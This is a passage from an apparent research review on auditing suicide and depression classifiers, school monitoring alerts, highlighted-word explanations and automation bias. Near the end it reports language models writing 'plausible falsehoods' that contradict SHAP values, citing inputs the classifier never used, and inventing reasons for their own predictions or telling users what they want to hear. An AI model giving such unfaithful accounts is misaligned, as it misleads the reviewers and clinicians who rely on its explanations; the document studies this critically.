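The directional tests reveal problems that accuracy scores do not show. RoBERTa labelled every test tweet in the smaller Twitter collection correctly, but passed the denial test in only 35 of 57 cases. Across the models, directional results had almost no correlation with standard performance (0.016).

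Performance on the pronoun tests correlated with accuracy (0.72), so Novikova and Shkaruta conclude that the models rely on first-person pronouns. But these tests check only the label after the swap. A classifier that ignored pronouns and was right about the original text would also pass. Comparing the scores before and after each swap would have given better evidence.

DECK can't show whether classifiers rely on swearing. None of its tests edits a swear word, and the researchers removed curse words from the larger Twitter collection before training. The tests also leave out the symptom descriptions that the models were most likely to miss, because the researchers kept a sentence describing a symptom only if at least two of the three models classified it as depressed.

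Adding a denial is an awkward way to change a post's meaning. People who aren't suicidal rarely say so, so an unprompted denial might reasonably worry a reader. A classifier can also give denials too much weight. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* describes a language model that missed some cases of self-harm in clinical notes, apparently because it weighted the patient's denial of suicidal intent above the behaviour recorded in the note.

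### Newer tests

*TrustMH-Bench* (2026) adds noise to characters, words and sentences at three intensities and measures how well a model maintains its performance. This test is relevant to posts full of typing errors, but a classifier that only matched keywords could do well on it as long as the keywords stayed readable.

*A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) compared passages from the same person's interview that discussed symptoms a lot or only a little. Scores from text models rose sharply on the symptom-heavy passages, while scores from audio models hardly changed. The text models clearly respond to talk about symptoms, but the passages differ in both vocabulary and meaning, so the comparison can't show which of the two affects the scores.

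*EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with controlled edits to depression interviews. The edits deleted evidence of a symptom, had the speaker retract or deny it, or added a statement about another person or the wrong time period. Three language models then judged whether the interview contained enough evidence about the symptom. Human annotators who could not see the intended answers matched them for 80% to 92% of the edits, depending on the type of edit. Individual language models matched them for only 4% to 28%.

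The gap is large, but the models' scores may understate how well they read the interviews, because they also had to apply precise definitions of absent, partial, conflicting and sufficient evidence. One model scored zero on five of the six types of error, which may reflect trouble with the task format as much as with the interviews. The counts were also small, and only 11 edits added a statement about another person. After Xu and colleagues fixed mismatches between the prompts and the checking software, the models still fell well short of the 85% target.

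The models differed most visibly on denials. After the repairs, Gemini treated an inserted denial as sufficient evidence against the symptom in 10 of its 16 valid answers, while Claude did so in none of its 5.

Hate-speech research has tests closer to what suicide classifiers need. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) compares hateful statements with harmless ones that use similar words, including posts that quote hate speech to oppose it. A similar test for suicide classifiers could pair "I want to kill myself" with a helpline volunteer's post that quotes the sentence.

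### UNMASK: find the cues, then edit them out

All these tests require someone to decide in advance what to edit. *UNMASK* automates that step by searching the data for cues before testing which ones the classifier uses.

1. **Propose cues.** A language model reads batches of texts without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For a suicide dataset, one rule might be "the text contains 'filler'". Software and a second language model then remove duplicates and repair or reject faulty rules.
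2. **Check them statistically.** The software runs every rule on the training texts and keeps those that go with a label more often than chance would explain. The link must appear again in texts held back for this purpose.
3. **Edit them out.** A quick screen first checks whether the classifier favours the cue's label even when that label is wrong. A language model then rewrites texts to remove the cue and keep the meaning. The rule confirms that the cue has gone, and a model from a different developer checks the meaning. If either check fails, the first model tries again with feedback.
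4. **Measure the shift.** For each pair, the software calculates

shift = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives the cue's label. The classifier counts as using the cue if the average probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

The main experiment used natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The language model proposed 625 cues, and the procedure narrowed them to ten that were associated with a label in the data. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Both relied on negation words as a sign of contradiction, but RoBERTa showed no reliable dependence on three other contradiction cues that BERT used.

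The cue with the strongest statistical link was an "always" or "every" in the first sentence and a "never" or "no" in the second. It failed the test on both classifiers, but this is weak evidence that the cue had no effect. Only 27 edited pairs were available, and the average estimated fall was 7.4 points, larger than for some cues that passed. A small audit of a suicide classifier could likewise miss the effect of a rare keyword only because too few posts contained it.

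BERT used none of the five cue words tested in one film-review dataset and none of the eight in another. Removing words such as "terrible" and "excellent" while preserving the opinion shifted the predicted probability by less than one point on average. The classifier could still depend on similar words, since a rewrite that keeps a review negative without "terrible" will often contain another negative word. The same problem arises when an auditor changes "kill myself" to "end my life". A steady score shows that the classifier doesn't depend on "kill", but a classifier that relied on a longer keyword list would give the same result.

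The result most relevant to profanity comes from classifiers of toxic comments, where removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 66 points, the largest effect of the ten cues. This is an upper limit, because the rewrites often removed several cues at once. Insults are also often part of what makes a comment toxic, whereas a swear word in a suicidal post may add no evidence that the writer is suicidal.

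The quality of the edits limits all these results. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 kept the correct label. Some of the six failures softened the text, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". That would matter a great deal in a suicide audit, where "I never want to wake up" would become "I rarely want to wake up".

*UNMASK* does not cover mental-health text. Running it on a suicide dataset looks affordable, since proposing the cues and writing the edits for the inference task cost about $10 in model fees. Its rules could cover a list of swear words but can't express a broad topic such as hopelessness, or a writing style.

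### Drug use inferred from alcohol

Language models that nobody has trained on a particular dataset can also take shortcuts. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, gave several of them hospital notes about patients' social history and asked whether each patient's drug use was current, past, or absent or unknown. They then measured how often the models reported drug use that the notes did not record. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B with instructions but no worked examples:

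| Notes with no recorded drug use | Full note | Alcohol words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Patient drinks or used to drink | 66.2% | 55.2% |
| Patient doesn't drink, or drinking is unknown | 28.8% | 25.2% |

The gap between the two groups in the full notes is 37 points, but deleting the alcohol words from drinkers' notes lowered false findings by only 11 points. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as other details in the notes of people who drink. Comparing texts that contain a keyword with different texts that don't can therefore greatly overstate the keyword's effect.

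Deleting words can also remove information that a wording edit has to preserve. With three worked examples in the prompt, deleting the alcohol words from the second group's notes raised false findings from 11.7% to 16.2%. One possible reason is that the deletions affected statements such as "denies alcohol", which had helped the model conclude that the patient used no drugs.

Sakib and colleagues also found a higher rate of false findings among drinkers who were men (71.2%) than among those who were women (53.7%). The notes came from different patients, so the comparison can't show that gender itself caused the gap. Changing only the gendered words in each note, as DECK did with pronouns, would be a better test.

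### A test with four versions of each post

The two kinds of edit work best together. An auditor can write each post in four versions, with and without the keyword and with and without distress:

| | With the keyword | Without the keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | "I'm so fucking tired of being alive" | "I'm so tired of being alive" |
| No distress | "I'm so fucking tired of being on hold" | "I'm so tired of being on hold" |

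Suppose an auditor writes 100 such sets and runs two imaginary classifiers on them. Each cell then has 100 posts, and the table shows how many each classifier flags.

| Posts | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Distress with keyword | 95 | 94 |
| Distress without keyword | 55 | 86 |
| Keyword only | 48 | 9 |
| Neither | 4 | 3 |

The keyword effect is the average change in the flag rate when the keyword is added and the meaning stays the same. For classifier A, it is [(95 − 55) + (48 − 4)] ÷ 2 = 42 points. For classifier B, it is [(94 − 86) + (9 − 3)] ÷ 2 = 7 points.

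The meaning effect is the average change when distress is added and the keyword stays the same. It is [(95 − 48) + (55 − 4)] ÷ 2 = 49 points for A and [(94 − 9) + (86 − 3)] ÷ 2 = 84 points for B. Classifier A responds to meaning, but the swear word has almost as much influence.

With 100 posts per cell, and assuming the posts are independent, the 95% margin of error is roughly 7 points for A's keyword effect and 5 for B's. The difference between the classifiers is far too large to be due to chance, but B's keyword effect could be from about 2 to 12 points.

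An ordinary test set would barely distinguish the two classifiers. Suppose half its posts express distress, and the keyword appears in 95% of those and in 5% of the others. Only 5% of the test set would then be posts that could reveal A's fault, namely distressed posts without the keyword and other posts with it. Classifier A catches 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 55% = 93.0% of the distressed posts and wrongly flags 0.05 × 48% + 0.95 × 4% = 6.2% of the others. By the same calculation, B catches 93.6% and wrongly flags 3.3%. Accuracy is therefore about 93% for A and about 95% for B.

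The fault matters more on a platform where the keyword is a weaker sign of distress. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts express distress, and the keyword appears in 40% of those and 15% of the rest. Classifier A would find 71 of the 100 and raise about 1,050 false alarms, while Classifier B would find 89 with about 390 false alarms.

The same sets can test the highlights. Suppose B scores the first post in the set 0.93 with the swear word and 0.91 without it. A display that makes the swear word the reddest in the post gives the reviewer a false reason to distrust a sound decision. If A scores the "on hold" post 0.71 with the swear word and 0.06 without it, the same highlighting is accurate. A SHAP attribution won't exactly match a single score difference, but if large mismatches occur in many sets, the red words are a poor guide to what would change the classifier's decision.

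### A protocol for an audit

1. **Fix the question first.** Choose the keywords that the system highlights most often, and test one keyword or group of keywords at a time. Before running anything, write down the score threshold and how large a keyword effect would count as a failure.

2. **Write the original posts.** Ask people with counselling or clinical experience who did not build the classifier. They should invent the posts, without copying real users' posts or mentioning methods of self-harm. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) shows one way to do this, in which writers take the part of fictional clients and turn statements of risk factors into things those clients might type.

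3. **Write the other versions.** The same people can write the edits, or a language model can draft them if it comes from a different family than the system under test. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) offers useful rules for an editor: change nothing else, even awkward phrasing, and reject an edit that isn't feasible. Its software also rejects rewrites shorter than 0.75 or longer than 1.30 times the original.

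4. **Cover the likely confusions.** *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) compared a language model's labels with human ones. Its false positives often came from awareness posts, metaphor, humour and stories about other people. For suicidal thinking, it tended to miss indirect wishes to die. The audit should include all of these.

5. **Have clinicians check the meaning.** Two clinicians read the versions separately and in random order, without knowing the intended cell or the classifier's score. For each one, they decide whether it expresses distress and how urgent it is. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* provides a good rule for suicidal language, which is that it should be first-person, current and authentic. The clinicians then compare the versions side by side and confirm that only the intended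 feature changed.

6. **Settle disagreements.** A third clinician decides disputed cases. If the meaning is still unclear, drop the whole set of four and report how many sets were dropped. Jokes will probably cause the most trouble.

7. **Run the system as reviewers use it.** Keep the live threshold and display settings, and save the label, score and highlight for every version. Report all four flag rates and both effects, with margins of error, for each keyword and type of edit.

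8. **Keep the posts out of training.** Novikova and Shkaruta added sentences from failed tests to their training data, and the F1 of one classifier on another dataset rose from 0.12 to 0.66. That is a reasonable way to improve a classifier, but the next audit then needs new sentences.

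## What do highlighted words do to the people who review flagged posts?

An audit can show in advance whether a classifier relies on keywords, but a reviewer has to judge each flag from what is on the screen. The best-documented reviewers handle flags for schools. Monitoring companies scan what students write and search for on school accounts and devices, and alert the school to signs of suicide risk, self-harm or violence.

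*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor students online. Ten reported that AI flags students' activity automatically, and 12 reported monitoring students around the clock. Only six reported having a human team that reviews flags. At the other eight, the first person to judge a flag is probably someone at the school.

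### Alerts in four school districts

About 1,500 US school districts use software from Gaggle, one of the larger companies, to monitor roughly 6 million students, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). Bryan and Lurye obtained records from Vancouver, Washington, and figures from Owasso, Oklahoma. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) covers Lawrence, Kansas, and Polk County, Florida.

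| District | Period | Gaggle alerts | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
| Vancouver | One year | Alerts about nearly 2,200 students | About 10% of all students |
| Owasso | One school year | Nearly 1,000 | 281 for suicide, 168 for harassment |
| Polk County | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalizations |

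The counts are hard to compare. Polk County has more than 100,000 students, about five times as many as Vancouver, yet its school safety programme received far fewer alerts over a longer period. The districts probably differ in what they monitor or in which alerts they count.

In Lawrence, homework caused more than 200 of the false alarms. Natasha Torkzaban, a former student, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". In Vancouver, the false alarms included an essay about consent and a short story with a mildly violent scene. These cases look like keyword matching, but nobody outside the company has tested the classifier on edited versions of the essays, so we can't tell which words it used.

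A flag can have serious consequences even when the reviewer has the whole conversation. Lurye describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee who made an offensive joke about killing people in a chat with classmates. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother blamed technology that picks up "random words" without their context. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the product as intended and should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. Tennessee law also limited the school's choices, because it requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police.

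School officials say the alerts are worth the trouble. In Lawrence, they credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A Vancouver counsellor who receives three or four alerts a month said Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, though students find workarounds once they know about it. Another said even a less serious alert is a chance to meet a student for the first time.

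A false-alarm rate of two-thirds isn't unusual for a screening tool for rare events, and a school might reasonably accept it to catch dozens of emergencies. But the Lawrence alerts also covered matters such as nudity, so not all of the remaining third involved students at risk of suicide. The counts also don't show what would have happened without the software. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring measurably lowers student suicide rates, and they cite a 2023 study by RAND, a research organization, that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

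Lawrence has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods. Nine current and former students are suing the district over the monitoring. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of their legal fees for delaying the release of public records. The district says it needs such software to comply with laws including the Children's Internet Protection Act, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026). The trial is due to start on January 4, 2027.

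### What Gaggle's reviewers see

Gaggle's staff read flagged items before a school hears about them. Its *Student Trust and Privacy Center* describes two stages of review. One reviewer screens out false positives, and a second looks more carefully at the remaining items and judges their urgency. The company then emails the school, or calls if the threat seems immediate.

Gaggle says that in one school year its reviewers sent alerts for less than 3% of the content its AI had flagged. If that figure and the one from Lawrence applied to the same material, 1,000 automatic flags would produce fewer than 30 alerts, and schools would judge only about ten of those to be real concerns. A Gaggle reviewer would therefore spend nearly all day reading harmless writing, which makes it easy to become inattentive.

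A reviewer may also have little context. In an account published by Gaggle, a safety representative who is a licensed English teacher compares her work to a detective's and says she typically has only a short excerpt of a student's work. She starts by checking whether the student has other flagged items.

Reviewers have also been short of time. Keierleber (2022), in *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives*, interviewed eight former moderators and reported pressure to review 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Most first-stage reviewers were contractors paid $10 an hour, and none of the contractors interviewed had experience in mental health. Patterson said moderators who felt rushed might not suit the job. A company spokeswoman said contractors made only a first pass and forwarded anything doubtful. Several former moderators believed their work had protected children, and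 one recalled finding a student's suicide note.

Keierleber reported that Gaggle's algorithm relied largely on keyword matching at the time. It routinely flagged essays on *To Kill a Mockingbird*. It also flagged words such as "gay" and "lesbian", which the company said it included to protect vulnerable students from harassment, and an assignment in which a Minneapolis student described a past suicide attempt and how music had since helped him cope. Bryan and Lurye describe the more recent software as a machine-learning algorithm.

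Other companies give reviewers different information. Securly's *How do I choose the confidence level when creating custom email alerts* explains that its software gives each flagged activity a confidence level, and schools can choose the level at which they receive an email. Securly also keeps a dictionary of flagged terms, and its analysts add a term only if they don't expect it to cause too many false alarms. Lightspeed Systems offers human review as an add-on to its alert product, and schools can switch it off. In an article by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which is suing a Texas district for its monitoring records, a Lightspeed executive says the company's AI looks for signs of distress and potential harm, "not things like bad words or flirting".

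### A school tool that highlights words

GoGuardian's Beacon shows reviewers highlighted words. When it raises an alert, a tab called "Rationale" displays screenshots from 15 minutes before and after, along with all the text that Beacon analysed on the page. GoGuardian's *Understand alert generation* says the tab gives counsellors "visibility into how Beacon's model reached its decision", and that the software highlights terms "associated with the detected phase". The phases are Beacon's categories, which GoGuardian's *Alert Card Anatomy* lists as active planning, suicide ideation, self-harm, help and support, and suicide research.

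The documentation doesn't explain how the software chooses the terms, and public sources don't show whether Beacon or any of its competitors uses attributions such as SHAP. Highlights based on attributions may reflect what the classifier used, but highlights based on a list of words for each category would be the same whatever it had used, so they wouldn't explain its decision. GoGuardian's *Rationale Tab Updates* (2021) describes the highlighted words as those that "may be related to suicide and self-harm". This wording fits a list at least as well as it fits attributions, because it describes the words' topic and not their effect on a score.

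Beacon's classifier does more than match words against a list. According to GoGuardian's *How Beacon works*, the company trained its models on data labelled by people with experience of mental-health risks. Such a model could recognize that a page offers help to suicidal people and assign it to "help and support", while the display highlights "suicide" and "self-harm". A counsellor who looked only at those words would miss the most useful part of the classification, which is that the page offers help.

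GoGuardian's *Investigate an alert* tells reviewers to read the full text, "not just the highlighted terms in isolation", and distinguishes one flagged term in an academic paper from repeated, specific language across several pages. It also advises staff to write down why they consider an alert a false positive, and to get a second review before closing an alert they are unsure about.

This is sound advice, but according to the same instructions, the tab should contain highlighted terms, and if the section is missing, the record may still be loading. If Beacon flagged a text like the pet post, the display would have to mark ordinary words such as "toys" or "without", or show no highlights and look incomplete.

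### Alerts from chatbots and searches

Some alerts outside dedicated school monitoring also reach people with little training in suicide risk. Khan Academy, an education charity with an AI tutor, alerts teachers and designated administrators when OpenAI's moderation tool gives a student's message a high-confidence score for problems such as threats or self-harm. Instagram can alert a parent when a teenager repeatedly tries to search for phrases related to suicide or self-harm, according to SWGfL, a British online-safety charity.

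The audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash gives the clearest account of what a live classifier misses. Stamatis and colleagues report that clinicians read the 344 conversations that the audit's language model had flagged and Ash's own safety classifier had not, and confirmed suicidal thinking or self-harm in 80. In 77 of these, the chatbot had given the user crisis resources, so the classifier's miss didn't leave the user without help.

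One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and colours stood for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag the messages. The audit found this failure only because it included conversations the classifier had not flagged.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output with too little checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Explanations are supposed to reduce it by giving people something to check. Most of the relevant experiments tested doctors, and none described here tested highlighted words in mental-health posts.

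In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios, five without computer advice and 12 with advice that the researchers had written to look like a model's output. A third of the recommendations were wrong.

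The advice came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- **None:** the recommendation alone.
- **Placebo:** a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes.
- **Features:** four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction.
- **Prescribing rules:** experts' rules of thumb, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

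Five experienced specialists had rated each drug for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). Without advice, the clinicians' choices averaged 0.357. These are the averages with advice:

| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice made the clinicians' choices worse. Their choices were worst on average when the wrong advice came with a list of features, the only form of wrong advice that led to significantly worse choices than no advice. The clinicians' average confidence in those choices was 3.67 out of 5, the same as without advice.

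Like highlighted words, a list of features picks out a few true details and leaves the person to connect them to the recommendation. But the experiment doesn't prove that the features themselves did harm, because the difference between 0.262 and the 0.298 for wrong advice without an explanation could easily be due to chance. The prescribing rules did somewhat better, perhaps because a clinician can notice when a rule conflicts with the recommended drug, but that difference is also uncertain.

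The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a larger experiment from 2023, led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants were asked to diagnose patients with respiratory failure. A model helped them by rating the likelihood of conditions such as pneumonia. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, the closest equivalent to coloured words in a post, which colour the parts of a chest X-ray that the model used most.

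The clinicians' accuracy without help was about 73%. A reasonably good model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The clinicians also saw predictions from deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely for patients aged 80 or older. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The heatmaps marked irrelevant areas, such as bones whose density reveals age, but didn't help clinicians regain the lost accuracy.

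This result casts serious doubt on the idea that a silly highlight will warn the reviewer. Bones outside the lungs are about as irrelevant to pneumonia as a swear word is to suicide, and the participants were clinicians working in their own field. Text may still be easier to judge than a heatmap, since everyone can read the word "fucking" but few people have practice interpreting heatmaps. Jabbour says the difficulty is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means.

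The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, had a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with maps of the important areas added. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons also saw the three versions in the same order, so some of the gain could have come from looking at the scans again.

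Another of the eight studies compared counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the model to decide differently, with LIME and another attribution method. Its 118 participants, who were not medical experts, reported better understanding, trust and satisfaction with the counterfactual explanations. The greater trust is not clearly a benefit, because trust helps only when the model is right.

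Other studies don't test what happens when the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that persuades people to accept any advice would look like a success.

The closest experiment to reviewing posts concerned hate speech. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on professional social media moderators. The moderators often ignored generic explanations, which didn't affect their speed. Structured explanations cut their decision time by 7.4%. With the same saving, a moderator who handles 300 items an hour could handle about 24 more. Because this finding is about speed, it doesn't establish that explanations help moderators reject wrong flags.

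Researchers can test whether people read explanations critically. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), clinicians chose insulin doses with help from a model. In ten cases, without telling the clinicians, the researchers shuffled the model's explanations so that they no longer matched the patient. A similar test for post reviewers would keep each flag but move the red highlighting to other words. If reviewers' decisions stayed the same, the highlighting would have had no influence. If they confirmed more flags whenever an alarming word turned red, the highlighting would be influencing them whether or not the classifier had used that word.

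### How a red keyword could mislead

The experiments suggest several ways in which highlights could lead a reviewer astray, although nobody appears to have measured them on mental-health posts.

Colour directs a moderator's attention. In the commute post, "killing" would stand out in red, while "commute" and "pizza", which show that the writer is only annoyed, would be faint or uncoloured. This hardly matters in a three-sentence post, but a moderator with 12 seconds to judge a long chat log may read little besides the red word. If "kill" is highlighted in a page of text, the moderator could also miss that the speaker is a character in a story or a helpline volunteer quoting someone else.

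A keyword highlighted in red can also make a wrong flag look well founded. "Killing" is relevant to a suicide classifier, just as the patient's symptoms were relevant to an antidepressant. A reviewer who sees it highlighted may feel that the computer has produced evidence, when it has only marked a word already in the post. The risk is greatest when the highlight is plausible, because an odd one gives the reviewer a reason to hesitate.

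But hesitation can be harmful when the flag is right. Suppose a classifier correctly flags "I'm so fucking tired of being alive", but the display highlights only the swear word. A hurried reviewer might mistake the flag for another false alarm about bad language and dismiss it. The same could happen with the pet post if "Biscuit" were the reddest word. In both cases, the reviewer would have noticed a real fault in the explanation, or even in the classifier, but made the wrong decision about the person.

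Reviewers who see only flagged posts also get a distorted impression of the classifier. They see alarming words highlighted in the posts it caught, but never see the quietly worded posts it didn't flag, such as the pet post. To correct this impression, an operator has to show reviewers some unflagged posts, as in the Ash audit, where clinicians read a random sample of conversations.

### What highlights are good for

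Highlighted words can help a reviewer find the relevant passage. Beacon displays all the text on a web page, including parts the screenshot doesn't show, so a counsellor could spend minutes looking for the one sentence that matters. Even unfaithful highlighting can be useful here, as long as the reviewer reads the surrounding text and the display doesn't present the words as the classifier's reasons.

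Highlights can also help reviewers spot an obviously mistaken flag. If the essay that Torkzaban edited had reached a school official with only "mental health" in red, the official could have dismissed it in a few seconds. The heatmap experiment is a reason not to rely on this, but its clinicians were making difficult diagnoses, and the model might have detected something they had missed. Someone reading a college essay has much less reason to defer to the software.

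Highlights may be even more useful across many posts. One red word rarely shows what is wrong with a classifier. But if reviewers dismiss 200 flags on homework and the same few words are red in most of them, the school has a good idea of what to ask the company to fix. Lawrence officials similarly adjusted Gaggle's settings to reduce false alerts after it wrongly flagged photography students' work as nudity. Someone would still need to check the pattern by running edited posts through the classifier, because the highlights could misidentify the words behind the flags in the same way every time.

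Whether highlights help overall depends on which mistakes they prevent and which they cause. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 flags, of which 100 concern people at risk. With highlights, they finish sooner and correctly dismiss 60 more of the 900 false alarms, but they also wrongly dismiss three more of the 100 real cases. The reviewers make 57 more correct decisions overall, so the highlights would look beneficial in a study that reported only accuracy and speed. But three more people at risk would get no follow-up, and many counsellors would not accept that to avoid 60 unnecessary conversations, particularly those who see a false alarm as a chance to meet a student. A useful study therefore has to report missed cases and false alarms separately.

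### What the rules ask of reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on that output too much. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A contractor with 12 seconds per item and no background in mental health would probably be a poor choice for this work.

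These duties wouldn't cover every tool that screens for suicide risk. The Act's high-risk category includes many medical devices and systems for triaging emergency patients. In education, its list of high-risk uses includes admissions, assessment and detecting cheating in exams, but not screening students' writing for signs of distress. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by more than a year.

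US law on clinical software relies more directly on explanations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely primarily on the software. According to the University of Michigan, guidance from the Food and Drug Administration also calls on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible for the same reason.

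Highlighting words in red could appear to meet that condition without doing so. If a hospital's classifier flags a note because of the word "previous" but the display highlights "wants to die", the clinician can review the patient's words but not the basis for the flag. Even an accurate display may not be enough. In the Michigan experiment, heatmaps showed clinicians what the biased models had used, and the clinicians' accuracy still fell. The exemption also applies to software for health professionals, so it sets no standard for what a moderator, teacher or parent should see before acting on an alert.

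## Can classifiers or explanations be built to follow meaning?

A remedy can change the explanation, the classifier or both. Phrase-level attributions, for example, can show more of what a classifier used, but they do not change its decisions.

### Prose written from attribution scores

Some systems pass the attributions to a language model, which describes them in ordinary sentences. Ajayi and colleagues did this for the Social Media Screener. The rewording changes only the explanation, because the classifier has already scored the post.

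The main argument for prose explanations is that reviewers can read them. Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025), in *From Explainability to Action*, point out that a SHAP plot gives a psychiatrist in a 15-minute consultation one more thing to interpret. They propose using a language model as a "translation engine" that would combine the SHAP or LIME output with the patient's history and clinical guidelines, then write a short summary of what the classifier found and why. The paper presents this design without testing it, and acknowledges that fluent prose may misrepresent the classifier's reasoning.

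Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Enhance Machine Learning Interpretability and Predictive Performance*, built a system of this kind. Their classifier used data from 42,464 emergency visits to predict which mental-health patients would return within 30 days. A language model then turned the SHAP values into a narrative. Two experts checked the narratives for errors, including mismatches with the patients' records and the SHAP values, and the researchers report 99% accuracy. Language models can therefore report attributions reliably. But most of the inputs were hospital-record entries, such as a night-time arrival, which mean much the same for every patient, whereas the meaning of a word like "killing" varies from post to post.

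The language model also receives only the post and the attributions, not a description of how the classifier works. Suppose the phrase classifier and the points classifier, whose SHAP values are identical, both flag "I keep thinking about killing myself". For either one, a language model would probably write that the classifier flagged the post because the writer is considering suicide, an interpretation that comes from the language model's own reading of the post. This is a fair description of the phrase classifier, which responds mainly to "killing" and "myself" together, but it is wrong for the points classifier, whose score would rise just as much for a post about killing time at an airport.

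In an early example, *Detecting mental disorder on social media* (2024) used ChatGPT to comment on a depression classifier's output. For one post, ChatGPT described the highlighted words as signs of severe depression, including a "fixation" on failure, although the attribution showed only how much weight the word "failure" had. ChatGPT also wrote that the classification fitted the apparent intensity of the writer's symptoms, so a reviewer would have seen the label endorsed as well as explained.

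*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) measured how often explanations written by language models contradict the SHAP values they are based on. Five models were given the top three SHAP values behind decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. They described the direction of a feature's effect correctly between 71% and 99% of the time. In 86% of the errors, a model presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. The researchers call these errors "plausible falsehoods". The two smallest models misdescribed more than half of the favourable features in this way, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

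Some models also cited information that the classifier never received. Although the prompts for the student data stated that the classifier had not used the students' health, GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its explanations for students in poor health. In nearly half of those mentions, it wrote that health affected the outcome.

The same tendency could hide a serious fault in a suicide classifier. In Islam and colleagues' system, "goodbye" was among the words that pushed correctly flagged posts away from "suicidal". A language model might list "goodbye" as a reason for the flag because the word seems like a warning sign, and the reviewer would not learn that it had counted against the flag.

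Developers can check prose explanations automatically. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each feature's value, rank and direction from the text. The system compares these with the SHAP table and returns any errors for correction. But *How good is my story?* (2024) notes that agreement with SHAP shows faithfulness to the classifier only if the SHAP values are faithful, and that SHAP can't confirm any assumptions the language model adds. For example, if the prose reads "'killing' raised the score because the writer intends to die", the check covers only the claim that "killing" raised the score.

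### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can also replace both the classifier and the explanation method by classifying the post and then explaining its decision. But it may still produce a plausible reason that had little to do with that decision.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt a model's explanations of its own predictions. The model generates an explanation in the same way as a prediction, without access to how it made that prediction. It may also invent reasons or tell users what they want to hear. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) compares such explanations with experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the researchers had secretly switched.

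Asking a model for its reasoning can also change its decision. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate the severity of post-traumatic stress from 1,437 people's spoken accounts. Telling the largest Llama model to think step by step reduced its average error from 13.8 to 11.4 points on the questionnaire's scale, but the same instruction raised GPT-4o mini's from 13.7 to 14.2. If a classifier will be asked for reasons, developers should therefore test it with that request included.

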